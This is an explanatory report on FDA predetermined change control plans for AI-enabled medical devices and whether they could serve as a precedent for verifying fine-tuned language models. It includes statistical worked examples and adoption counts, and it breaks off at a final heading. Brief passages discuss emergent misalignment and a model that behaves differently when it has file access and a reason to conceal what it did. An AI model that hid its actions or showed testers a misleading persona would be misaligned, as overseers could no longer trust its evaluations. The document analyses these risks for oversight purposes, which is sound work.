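# FDA Predetermined Change Control Plans as a Precedent for Verifying Fine-Tunable Language Models

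## The question: does approval of a model cover its fine-tuned versions?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device in the United States. Some of these devices are software, and much of the newer software uses machine learning, in which a program gets better at a task by training on data. Since 2020 the FDA has allowed some manufacturers to submit a device with a predetermined change control plan, or change plan, which lists future changes to the device and explains how the manufacturer will make and test each one. Once the FDA has authorized the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

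Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar but harder problem. Developers test a model before they release it. Then they, their customers or members of the public fine-tune it, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. Each round of fine-tuning produces a new version, and it is unclear how far the original test results apply to it.

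### What the FDA authorizes

In US law a device is, roughly, any instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease and that does not work mainly by chemical action in the body. Software can qualify, such as a program that marks possible strokes on a brain scan. Congress excluded administrative software from the definition, such as a program that handles a hospital's appointments.

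The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk), and the route to market depends largely on the class. Most AI-enabled devices fall into Class II and take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A low- or moderate-risk device with no such predecessor can go through the De Novo route. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. The FDA "clears" 510(k) devices, "grants" De Novo requests and "approves" high-risk devices; "authorization" covers all three. The Congressional Research Service, in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), counts about 1,450 authorized AI-enabled devices, the first dating from 1995 and most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

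The FDA authorizes a particular device design for a particular intended use, the medical purpose for which the manufacturer may sell the device. The evidence for the authorization comes from tests of that design. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. If the manufacturer changes the device enough, the design that was tested is no longer the one on sale, so the manufacturer must go back to the FDA.

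Whether a change to a device requires a new FDA submission depends on how the device was authorized. A device cleared through 510(k) needs one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in the intended use. The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval, which needs a supplementary application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. The manufacturer documents changes below these thresholds in its own records and, for devices with premarket approval, also reports them to the agency periodically.

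### Why retraining fits this badly

These rules suit a product whose design changes rarely, but makers of software that learns from data expect to retrain it, and retraining is often the reason for using machine learning. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from April 2019, was the agency's first long treatment of the problem. It distinguished "locked" algorithms, which always return the same result for the same input, from adaptive ones, which change their behavior through a defined learning process, so that the same scan may produce different outputs before and after an update.

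Up to 2019, the FDA had typically authorized only locked algorithms. A manufacturer could still retrain one by hand and release the result as an update, but the agency expected that many such updates would involve new training data or a new model architecture and therefore require premarket review under its existing guidance. One of its examples is software that detects suspicious breast lesions on mammograms. If the manufacturer retrains it on more mammograms from the same kind of patient and it then catches more cancers, the medical purpose and type of image are the same, but performance has changed significantly. On the ordinary reading, that change requires a new submission, so the manufacturer has to file each time or leave the older, weaker version in use. The agency conceded that its traditional approach "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies".

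The FDA's answer was the change plan. Its 2019 paper proposed that manufacturers state in advance what they intended to change through learning and how they would keep the device safe while changing it. The paper warned that the FDA might need new legal authority to put the idea fully into effect, but the agency began authorizing devices with such plans before Congress acted. On February 7, 2020, it announced the authorization of the first cardiac ultrasound software that uses AI to guide the person holding the probe. The manufacturer had included a change plan, as the agency's *AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device Action Plan* (2021) notes. The law firm Covington & Burling's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes this as policy that emerged "by precedent", years ahead of the statute. Congress added section 515C to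 the federal device law on December 29, 2022. Under that section, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The agency published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on December 4, 2024. It later reissued the guidance, which the FDA's list of recent final guidance dates August 18, 2025. By September 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum had issued its own guidance on change plans for software of all kinds, according to *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a notice from Medmarc, an insurer of device companies.

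### Fine-tuning, the assistant persona and character

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) outlines two stages of training a language model. In pre-training, the model learns grammar, facts and general abilities by predicting next or missing words across billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on smaller datasets to improve its knowledge of a field, its style or its ability to follow instructions. Most leading models undergo some fine-tuning before public release. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), developers use fine-tuning to adapt models to particular uses, such as mathematics, and to align them with human preferences, and it can have a large effect on a model's abilities, especially on narrow tasks.

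A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products. After its release, a hospital, a bank or a hobbyist can also fine-tune it for their own purposes, producing a variant of the model.

Fine-tuning also strongly influences how a model behaves toward people. A model that has only been pre-trained has learned from internet text by all sorts of authors, and it can continue a passage in the voice of a patient teacher or a swindler, depending on what comes before. The developer's fine-tuning makes one kind of voice the default, usually that of a helpful and mostly candid assistant who declines certain requests. This default is called the assistant persona, and it is what users normally interact with and what most testers see.

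A model's character is broader than its persona. It includes what the model tends to pursue, refuse and conceal, even in situations nobody has tested. Two models could present the same assistant persona in ordinary conversation and still differ in character if, for example, one behaves quite differently when it has access to a company's files and a reason to hide what it did with them. Someone who calls a model safe to deploy is usually making a claim about its character, based mostly on observations of its persona.

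Since the persona is partly a product of fine-tuning, further fine-tuning can change it, intentionally or not. In some experiments, training on a narrow task led to broadly harmful behavior, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

### Why a verdict on the released model may not hold

Fine-tuned versions of a model are cheap to make, and there are many of them. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) sampled 300 of the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Commercial fine-tuning services repeat the same training setup for each customer's data, and organizations that keep a model current repeat theirs at each update. The paper's own experiments took 2,124 fine-tuning runs, which produced more trained models than the number of AI-enabled devices the FDA has authorized in three decades. Most of the nine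 models it fine-tuned were small by current standards, but the comparison gives an idea of the volume that case-by-case approval would face.

The paper's main finding is that a passing score on one model does not carry over even to another run of the same recipe (the same base model, dataset and training procedure), let alone to a run on different data. The experiment repeated one recipe, changing only the random seed, which settles matters such as which examples the run draws and in what order. The recipe trained RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on 2,000 examples to detect answers that another AI had made up. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several of those did little better than guessing. A detector from a failed run may flag nothing, which a user could mistake for a sign that no answers were made up. None of the model cards in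 the survey (the documents that accompany shared models) reported how often training fails.

That result concerns task performance, which a customer with labeled test data could check. Changes elsewhere in a model's behavior are harder to notice because nobody is looking for them. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) measures these changes directly and is one of the few papers to connect fine-tuning with the FDA's change plans. It observes that the plans, like a similar provision in the EU's AI Act, "presuppose evidence that an update changed behavior only where it was declared to". Usama and Qadir found no existing method that produces such evidence for language models, so they built one. Before training, the developer commits to a region of inputs that the update may affect, such as medical questions. After training, the old and new models answer the same stream of queries,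 and every differing answer to a query outside the region counts as leakage.

Leakage was the norm. In tests on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, only about 7 to 36% of the decisions changed by updates meant for one domain or policy were inside the declared region. The updates used LoRA, a popular low-cost form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Ordinary accuracy figures didn't show most of the damage. One medical update to a Qwen model changed 9.9% of the answers to questions outside medicine, and 7.7% of all answers outside medicine switched between right and wrong. Because the gains slightly outnumbered the losses, a regulator who looked only at average accuracy on those questions would have seen a 1.1-point improvement.

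Usama and Qadir did, however, reduce leakage by adding a training term that held the new model to the old one's answers on unlabeled prompts. Leakage fell far enough for them to certify, with a stated error rate, that it stayed under 5%. For multiple-choice answers, then, a developer can sometimes declare a limit on a change, stay within it, and prove it. The same method certified nothing in open-ended chat, where grouping the same requests differently on the hardware altered the substance of 11 to 21% of the unchanged model's replies. That much noise makes a real change hard to detect.

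Neither paper is about character, but it seems fair to extend their findings to it. If training on medical questions alters answers about law, there is little reason to assume that it leaves a model's honesty or refusals unchanged. Character also shows mostly in open-ended conversation and long tasks, and the only direct test of declared boundaries gave no certificate for that kind of output. This doesn't mean that the typical variant is dangerous. Many are probably no worse than the model they came from, but the original verdict can't be used to identify them.

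### The question

The FDA can authorize a medical device together with a bounded set of future changes. Could a government, an outside evaluator, or a developer deciding what its customers may do with a model do the same for language models?

This question has two versions. One could require every changed model to pass a test before anyone uses it. Change plans for devices work this way, where the manufacturer makes the changes itself, knows of every version and tests for a measurable medical result. Alternatively, one could seek a proof or finding that every model within some defined distance of the original has a property, including models nobody has built. Such a guarantee would make separate tests unnecessary, which matters when strangers make thousands of variants. Testing each variant is less demanding, but for character it works only if the test can detect a bad character in a model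 that appears in every way to have a good one.

The devices offer only partial guidance because they have narrow intended uses and because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device built on generative AI, which includes language models, as of June 2026. The relevant evidence therefore comes from the legal design of change plans, the record of the devices that have them, statistical and mathematical theory, experiments on fine-tuning and on detecting its effects, and regulators' recent attempts to extend the plans to generative AI.

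## What a predetermined change control plan authorizes

Section 515C, which Congress added in 2022, lets the FDA approve a plan for changes to a device with premarket approval that would otherwise need a supplementary application, "if the device remains safe and effective without any change". A manufacturer therefore can't get a weak device authorized by promising that later training will improve it. Under a plan for a 510(k) device, the device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, the older product with which the manufacturer compared it. The FDA may also require a plan to include labeling for safe use as the device changes, performance requirements for the changes, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended.

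The section does not address retraining or test data. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, FDA staff pointed out that the section applies to all devices, not only software, and stressed that plans are optional.

The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices gives the details of these plans. It is not binding. The word "should" marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. The wording and examples below come from the December 2024 version, which the August 2025 reissue seems to match in substance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a summary of the reissue for clients of the law firm Ballard Spahr, lists components, limits and examples that all match the earlier text, down to the page numbers.

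### The listed changes

A change plan is a separate section of the marketing application, with its own title and version number. The FDA reviews it together with the device. If the agency and the manufacturer can't resolve problems with the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and still get the device authorized.

The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists each change the manufacturer intends to make and the reason for it. The FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Only changes that would otherwise need a new submission belong on the list, since the manufacturer can make smaller changes without a submission.

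Three types of change are generally suitable:

- **Better measured performance.** The manufacturer retrains the model on new data from the same kind of patient and the same type of signal.
- **New inputs.** The device begins to accept images from another maker's scanner, for example, or takes the patient's age into account.
- **Use in a specific group.** The manufacturer adapts the device to some of the patients it already covers, once it has enough data on them.

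The FDA does not treat these as a complete list, and a change that suits one device may not suit another.

The description should also explain how the changes will reach devices in use. A manual update requires a person to review it or make a decision, whereas software makes an automatic update by itself, sometimes continuously. Updates can be global, meaning the same on every device on the market, or local, meaning they differ between hospitals or even patients. For local updates, the manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify them. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular disorder and installs the update only at the sites where it applies. The FDA is willing to consider plans with automatic updates but sees "an additional degree of complexity" in them, and it suggests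 that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go.

No plan may take a device outside its intended use. The FDA derives this limit from section 515C, although the section doesn't mention intended use. Changes should generally also stay within the device's indications for use, which state in more detail which condition and which patients it is for, because the FDA would find most changes to the indications hard to assess in advance. It may allow exceptions, such as specifying that the device can work with an additional piece of equipment.

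In its examples, the FDA reads the list of changes narrowly. One device checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and its plan covers retraining for higher sensitivity (the share of misplaced tubes it catches) and use with more X-ray machines. The manufacturer then uses the same image database to train the model to recognize pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The new function is just as accurate as the old one, but it needs a new submission because it isn't in the plan. Another device highlights abnormalities in shoulder ultrasounds of adults and children, and has a plan for improving its accuracy. After retraining, the manufacturer wants to advertise better performance in a subset of the children. The device's indications already covered those children, but the manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan did not list this change.

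### Making and testing each change

The second part of the plan, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will make, test and release each listed change. The FDA recommends that it cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and that it include a table showing which methods in each area apply to each change.

Data management covers how the manufacturer will collect, label and store new data. The data should represent the device's intended patients and settings, and the test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. Developers should not have access to the test set while they work on the model, because they may tune the model to it, knowingly or not. If the manufacturer plans to reuse a test set across updates, it should explain how it will keep information about that set from leaking into development. The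 protocol should also define the reference standard, which is the best available way of establishing each patient's true condition. This is often the judgment of a panel of clinicians, in which case the FDA asks how many clinicians were on the panel, what they saw and how the manufacturer settled disagreements.

The protocol should identify which parts of the software retraining may change and what will trigger it, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the data over time. A manufacturer that plans to change the model's architecture, for instance by adding layers to a neural network, should justify each change.

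The performance evaluation determines whether a changed device can go on sale. Before making any change, the manufacturer sets the study design, performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. It then compares the new version with both the original, unmodified device and the most recent previous version. Comparing it only with the previous version could let a series of small losses add up. The manufacturer should also check that characteristics it did not mean to change have not worsened, and that improving one measure has not made another unacceptably worse. For example, a detector can catch more disease simply by flagging more healthy people.

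The protocol should state that if a change misses its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, the manufacturer will record the failure and not implement the change. The manufacturer may run the test again only if an analysis of the cause shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan itself. This exception seems sensible for a broken scanner or a corrupted file, but it also gives the manufacturer some discretion over which failures count.

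Update procedures cover the release of an update and what follows it. The manufacturer should tell users on the label that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized plan, and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how to use it. After an update, the label should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It should not describe changes that are only planned, since users might believe their version already includes them. The FDA also expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance after release, including in patient subgroups.

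The guidance is less strict about rollback, the return of a device to its previous version, than about acceptance criteria, which must be in the plan before release. In an appendix of questions for manufacturers to consider, the FDA asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for rolling back an update, "if applicable", which leaves the conditions for undoing a release partly up to the manufacturer. This may matter little for software that a company controls centrally, because the company can usually withdraw an update once it knows of a problem.

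The plan's third part, the impact assessment, describes the benefits and risks of the listed changes, including the risk of bias against some patients, and explains how the tests in the protocol address those risks. It should compare the original device with versions that each include one change, discuss how the changes affect one another, and describe the cumulative effect of making them all. The manufacturer writes the assessment before any changed version exists, so it is a forecast, and the performance evaluation provides the evidence later.

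### Following the plan and departing from it

Before releasing a change to a device that has an authorized plan, the manufacturer checks that the plan lists the change and that the change followed the protocol and met its performance criteria. If so, the manufacturer documents the change in its quality system (the procedures and records that device law requires of manufacturers) and releases the new version. Otherwise, the ordinary rules for modified devices apply. Because the plan contains only changes significant enough to need a submission without it, a listed change that doesn't follow the protocol will usually need one.

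The FDA considers it a deviation when the manufacturer does not or cannot follow the plan. In a second scenario for the ventilator software, the manufacturer retrains the model on newly collected data, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. Although the plan lists this change, the FDA requires a new submission because the manufacturer's test differs from the agreed one. A manufacturer may skip a listed change, or submit it for ordinary review instead of using the plan, without this counting as a deviation.

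Deviating from an authorized change plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms meaning that a company may not lawfully put it on the market. The FDA can respond by, for example, seizing the product or seeking a court injunction. A change plan is in this respect stricter than a voluntary testing policy. Although the guidance describing change plans is not binding, a plan becomes part of the device's legal description once the FDA authorizes it.

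The arrangement depends heavily on the manufacturer's records. One goal of the protocol is for the manufacturer to generate the information it would otherwise have submitted to the FDA and keep it on file. If the manufacturer later applies to make a change the plan doesn't list, it should summarize the updates made under the plan so that the agency understands the current device, but the FDA doesn't intend to review their adequacy again. The agency reviews the test in advance and doesn't normally review the results, which is presumably why it gives so much weight to the quality system. For a device that needs premarket approval, the FDA must refuse the plan if the manufacturer's methods or facilities don't meet the quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it may withhold clearance if the failings are likely to pose a serious risk to health.

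Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too. So does continuing to use the plan after a significant change that it did not cover. FDA staff explained in the webinar that a plan is available only to the version of the device with which the agency authorized it.

Section 515C also limits which version of a device with a plan can serve as a predicate, the device that a company compares its own product with when seeking 510(k) clearance. The company must use the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. If the FDA clears a stroke detector and the manufacturer then updates it four times under its plan, a competitor must show that its product is equivalent to the original detector, not the fourth update. Without this rule, a version that the FDA had never examined could become the standard for other products, which might have plans of their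 own. The FDA adds that an updated version can serve as a predicate after the agency has cleared it in a later submission.

### A worked example: the patient monitor

The first hypothetical example in the guidance is software for intensive care units. It takes in signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen. An alarm sounds when its model detects a pattern that occurs at the onset of physiologic instability, the point at which a patient's condition starts to become dangerous.

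False alarms are a nuisance and may lead staff to ignore real ones. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms while maintaining or improving sensitivity, the share of patients with instability for whom the alarm sounds. To pass, the new version must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate than the original, and its sensitivity must stay within a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the test allows. The FDA uses placeholders for the baseline sensitivity (y%) and the margin (z%), and notes that a real plan should include specific criteria whenever possible.

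As an illustration with numbers that do not come from the FDA, suppose the original device has a sensitivity of 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points. The new version's true sensitivity must then be above 87%. A worse device might score above 87% on the test by luck, so the usual approach is to require the lower confidence limit to exceed 87%. With a one-sided 95% limit, a device whose true sensitivity was exactly 87% would pass only about one time in twenty.

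If the test includes *n* patients who became unstable and the alarm sounded for a share *p* of them, a standard approximation is:

lower limit = *p* − 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the retrained model catches 89.5% of 1,000 cases, the square root is about 0.0097 and the lower limit is 0.895 − 0.016, or about 87.9%, so the device passes. If it catches the same percentage of only 200 cases, the square root is about 0.0217 and the lower limit drops to about 85.9%, so the device fails.

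| Patients who became unstable | Correct alarms | Observed sensitivity | Lower limit | Above 87%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 895 | 89.5% | 87.9% | Yes |
| 200 | 179 | 89.5% | 85.9% | No |
| 200 | 180 | 90.0% | 86.5% | No |
| 200 | 181 | 90.5% | 87.1% | Yes |

With 200 test cases, the new version has to score slightly above the original's 90% sensitivity to show that it is not much worse. A model exactly as sensitive as the original would fail this test more than half the time, but with 1,000 cases it would pass about nine times in ten. A small test set therefore mainly blocks good updates, without making bad ones much more likely to pass. This gives the manufacturer a reason to collect more data, as a regulator would want.

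These calculations treat the original device's 90% sensitivity as exact, but the manufacturer would have estimated it from a sample too. If that sample were a separate group of 1,000 patients, the uncertainty in both estimates would put the lower limit for the difference between the new and the old device at about −2.7 percentage points. The update would still pass, but narrowly. A manufacturer could reduce this uncertainty by running both versions on the same patients.

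The margin also limits how many more patients a new version may miss. Of 1,000 patients who become unstable, the original device misses 100. A new version with a true sensitivity just above 87% would miss almost 130, and it could pass if the test set were large enough. The stated aim is to maintain or increase sensitivity, but the criterion allows a small loss in return for fewer false alarms. Whether a 3-point loss is too much is a clinical judgment that statistics can't settle. With a change plan, the FDA and the manufacturer make that judgment once, before the retraining, when neither knows how the new version will perform.

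In the FDA's first scenario, the manufacturer collects data and retrains and tests the model according to the protocol. The retrained model has a significantly lower false-alarm rate, and its sensitivity is within the margin. The manufacturer updates the label, informs users, documents the change and releases the new version without a submission.

### An ability that was not in the plan

In the second scenario, the manufacturer again retrains the model on additional data, this time hoping for higher sensitivity. Tests show that sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the new model can predict instability before it begins, which the old one could not. It wants to add this capability to the device's indications for use. The FDA requires a new submission because the plan did not include such a change and the protocol contains no methods for testing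 predictions of a future state.

This is a reasonable outcome when the manufacturer notices the ability and wants to advertise it. The FDA does not discuss what would happen if nobody noticed. The model in its scenario would not have qualified for release under the plan anyway, because it did not reduce false alarms. But another round of retraining could reduce them, keep sensitivity within the margin, and also produce the ability to predict.

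The tests might reveal this ability if it made the alarm sound some minutes before the onset of instability. They might well count those early alarms as false, which would raise the false-alarm rate, and someone would probably investigate. If instead the model's internal risk score rose early but stayed below the alarm threshold, both measures would look normal. The manufacturer would have made a listed change and met every criterion, so it would not have deviated from the plan. It could release the device with an ability that appeared neither in the application nor on the label.

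Monitoring might reveal the ability later. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will detect "new or previously unknown risks" after an update, and a hospital might notice a change in the monitor. But monitoring works best for effects that people know to look for or that cause visible harm.

It is less clear how the rules apply to a manufacturer that noticed the ability and kept quiet about it, because the FDA's reasoning starts from a scenario in which the company wants to make a new claim. The ordinary rule for significant changes applies whether or not the manufacturer advertises the change, but an ability that never influences the alarm arguably doesn't affect safety or effectiveness.

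An unnoticed ability to predict instability is probably harmless in a patient monitor and could even be useful. The example is more troubling as an illustration of what retraining can do, because the manufacturer trained and tested for one ability and discovered only by chance that the retraining had produced another.

### A check on each variant, not a guarantee over a set

When the FDA authorizes a plan, it authorizes the modifications listed in it without finding that every version they permit is safe. The FDA's wording can suggest otherwise, because the agency must reach a determination about the device, "including each modification specified in the PCCP" (its abbreviation for a change plan). But each modification is an entry on a list, such as retraining the model on more data from the same kind of patient. That one entry could produce many different models, depending on which data the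 manufacturer collects and even on the random seed, and none of them exists when the FDA makes its decision. The protocol also has a rule for versions that fail, which would be unnecessary if the FDA had already found every version to be safe.

Some notation makes the difference easier to see. Let *S* be the set of all versions that the manufacturer could produce by making the listed changes in the agreed way. Let *P*(*v*) mean that version *v* has the property we care about, in this case being safe and effective for its intended use. A guarantee over the set would be the statement:

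for all *v* in *S*, *P*(*v*)

A change plan contains no such statement. If *T* is the test in the modification protocol, the plan is a rule about release:

release *v* only if *v* is in *S* and *v* passes *T*

The rule can work even if many versions in *S* are bad. If a third of all possible retrained monitors had a sensitivity below 87%, it would be expensive for the manufacturer, but patients would be safe as long as the test stopped those versions. A guarantee about every version in *S* would then be false, because a single bad version refutes it. A true guarantee would, however, cover untested versions, which the plan does not authorize.

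The release rule establishes the safety of the devices on sale only if versions in *S* that pass *T* have *P*, with few exceptions. This is also a claim about the whole set, though a weaker one, and the FDA has to judge it when it reviews a plan. The limits on the list help reviewers do this. If a change keeps the same intended use, kind of patient and type of signal, they have some idea of what might go wrong and can see whether the protocol tests for it. The FDA itself connects testing to the range of changes when it notes that "more comprehensive testing can potentially support a broader set" of changes. Even the boundaries it suggests for automatic updates only make *S* smaller, without showing that everything inside them is safe.

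A version can pass *T* without having *P* for two reasons. The first is chance, as when a monitor with a sensitivity of 86% happens to do well on the patients in the test set. More data makes this less likely, and the confidence limit shows by how much. The second is that *T* may not measure something *P* depends on, and then a larger test set of the same kind doesn't help. With a million patients, the manufacturer would know the monitor's sensitivity almost exactly but might still not know that the monitor had learned to predict. For a device that turns a few signals into an alarm, reviewers can hope to think of most of what matters. But a language model's character extends to untested situations, so a test of character always leaves out part of what it is supposed to establish.

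## How device makers have used the plans

Change plans have been part of US device law for almost four years, but few AI-enabled devices have one. In the research letter *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases for AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. They found 794, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

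### Counting the plans

An earlier count gives an even lower share. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found 15 plans among the 1,016 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by the end of 2024, or 1.5%. Their total includes devices from the 1990s and 2000s, long before the FDA proposed the plans, which explains much of the difference. They also counted 53 plans across devices of all kinds, so most plans at that point belonged to products without AI, although the FDA had devised the idea for machine learning.

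Other counts are harder to reconcile with these. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) reports 28 plans among 168 devices authorized in 2024. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports 30 among 295 for 2025 in its *2025 Year in Review*. These add up to 58 plans in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) reports that 12 of the 86 authorizations that quarter included plans.

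| Period of authorization | AI-enabled devices | With a change plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years to the end of 2024 | 1,016 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 168 | 28 | 16.7% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |
| 2025 | 295 | 30 | 10% |
| April to June 2026 | 86 | 12 | 14% |

The FDA's records sometimes conflict on whether a device has an authorized plan. In January 2025 the agency cleared a version of Cardiac Guidance, software from Caption Health that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA's public database lists the device as having no authorized plan, but the agency reviewed and cleared one, according to its clearance letter. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review with data up to April 2026, found such conflicts between the database and the device summaries for 9 of 34 devices.

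Researchers may also be counting different things. One of the 12 authorizations from spring 2026 is for HeartFocus, another heart ultrasound product, whose plan the FDA had already cleared in an earlier submission. Counting authorizations rather than plans would include that plan twice. Dabek and colleagues date the first plan in their sample to the third quarter of 2023, although the FDA authorized a Caption Health product with a plan in February of that year. The true share of devices with a plan is uncertain, but even by the highest of these figures, five out of six have none.

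### What the plans allow

The public usually sees only an outline of a plan, in the summary that the FDA posts for each device. One of the more informative summaries is for Beacon Biosignals' SleepStageML, which the FDA cleared in December 2023. The software divides a recording of a sleeping patient's brain activity into sleep stages. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the plan allows the company to retrain the model on new data, change how it trains the model, or switch to a different model architecture. The company may also change how the software cleans up the signal, how it converts the model's output into sleep stages, and when it rejects a recording as too poor to use. Every change must be meant to improve sleep staging in the same patients. The company has to test clinical performance, and the plan sets acceptance criteria for each change, though Carvalho and colleagues don't give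 the numbers.

Clarius OB AI measures a fetus in ultrasound images to estimate its age and weight. Its change control plan lists four changes, three of which concern the model's architecture, training, and output processing. The manufacturer must compare the modified model with the original in clinical testing. The risks listed in the plan include unintended bias and overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data. The fourth change would let the software work with updated versions of the manufacturer's own scanner, after retraining and further tests.

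These plans put few limits on the inside of the model. Either company could replace its neural network with one of a different design and still be making a listed change. The output is much more restricted, because any replacement would still produce a sleep stage or a fetal measurement that an expert can compare with their own reading. The same is true of some newer devices with plans. Tyto Insights for Wheeze Detection, which the FDA cleared in June 2026, classifies a lung recording of 6 to 12 seconds as containing a wheeze or not. Large technical changes seem acceptable when the output is narrow enough to test well. A similar plan for a general-purpose language model would allow the same freedom inside the model, but the output would not be as narrow.

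The summaries vary in how much they disclose. Of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined, 90% had a public list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Just over a quarter lacked at least one of these. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions and 30% on direct messages to customers. In the radiology review, the summaries scored from 0 to 8 on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance, with an average of 5. None described continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The FDA may have seen these details in the full plans, but a hospital or an outside researcher can't check them.

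The FDA requires some disclosure for one type of device. Its order *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (Federal Register, 2026) took effect on June 17, 2026, and defines a category of software as including a change plan. The first device in the category was the Caption Health product from February 2023, which estimates the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. Manufacturers in this category must document how they will test each planned change, and the label must include a version history and the device's current performance. The order lists among the risks to health that carrying out the agreed modifications "leads to algorithm producing inaccurate output".

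### An update made under a plan

One manufacturer, IMVARIA, has published a detailed account of an update to its Fibresolve software. Fibresolve analyzes chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs that is hard to distinguish from about 200 related conditions. The FDA authorized the software in 2024 together with a predetermined change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version and lists IMVARIA among its authors' affiliations.

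The original model used only the CT scan. The new version combines that model's results with those of a second neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If those measurements are missing, the new version uses only the original model.

The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version had to meet the targets set for the original, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Specificity is the share of disease-free patients whom the software correctly identifies. The new version also had to satisfy a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points on both measures.

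The new version passed easily. The reported percentages imply that it found 37 of the 83 cases, against 34 for the original, and raised 26 false alarms among the other 217 patients, against 29. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so a loss of 10 points was very unlikely. It is less certain that the new version is better. The two versions disagreed about 10 patients, and these figures imply that the new one was right about 8 of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the improvement modest and not statistically significant.

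The margin seems generous for a device that originally found only 41% of cases. A version that found 32% could pass if the test were large enough, though it would miss nine more of every 100 patients with the disease. The company based the margin on the lower confidence limit for the original's performance, which for sensitivity was 31%. With this method, a smaller and less precise original study would have led to a wider margin, allowing a larger drop in performance.

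IMVARIA tested the new version on the same patients it had used to validate the original. None of them were in the training data, and using the same patients makes the comparison more precise. But the company already knew how the first version had performed on this group, and the result is limited evidence of how the new version would perform at other hospitals. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a new, independent validation.

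### What happened after release

Fibresolve shows that a manufacturer can make a fairly large change under a plan. But a published success is weak evidence of how often updates succeed, because manufacturers keep failed checks in their own records and have little reason to publish them. The studies that counted plans mostly describe devices at authorization, and the study of devices from 2024 could not assess later modifications or changes in real-world performance.

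No published study appears to compare recalls or injuries between devices with and without plans. Such a comparison would be difficult because few devices have plans and most of those are recent. It would also miss some of the likely harm. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring adaptive medical AI after it goes on sale, points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual loss of performance, which is not a reportable event. If retraining made a device slightly worse at finding a disease, the extra missed cases might never appear in the database.

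Device makers have adopted the plans, but there isn't yet a track record to show whether the plans keep devices safe. Anyone who cites them as a model for other kinds of AI is therefore relying on the design of the rules.

### Why most manufacturers go without

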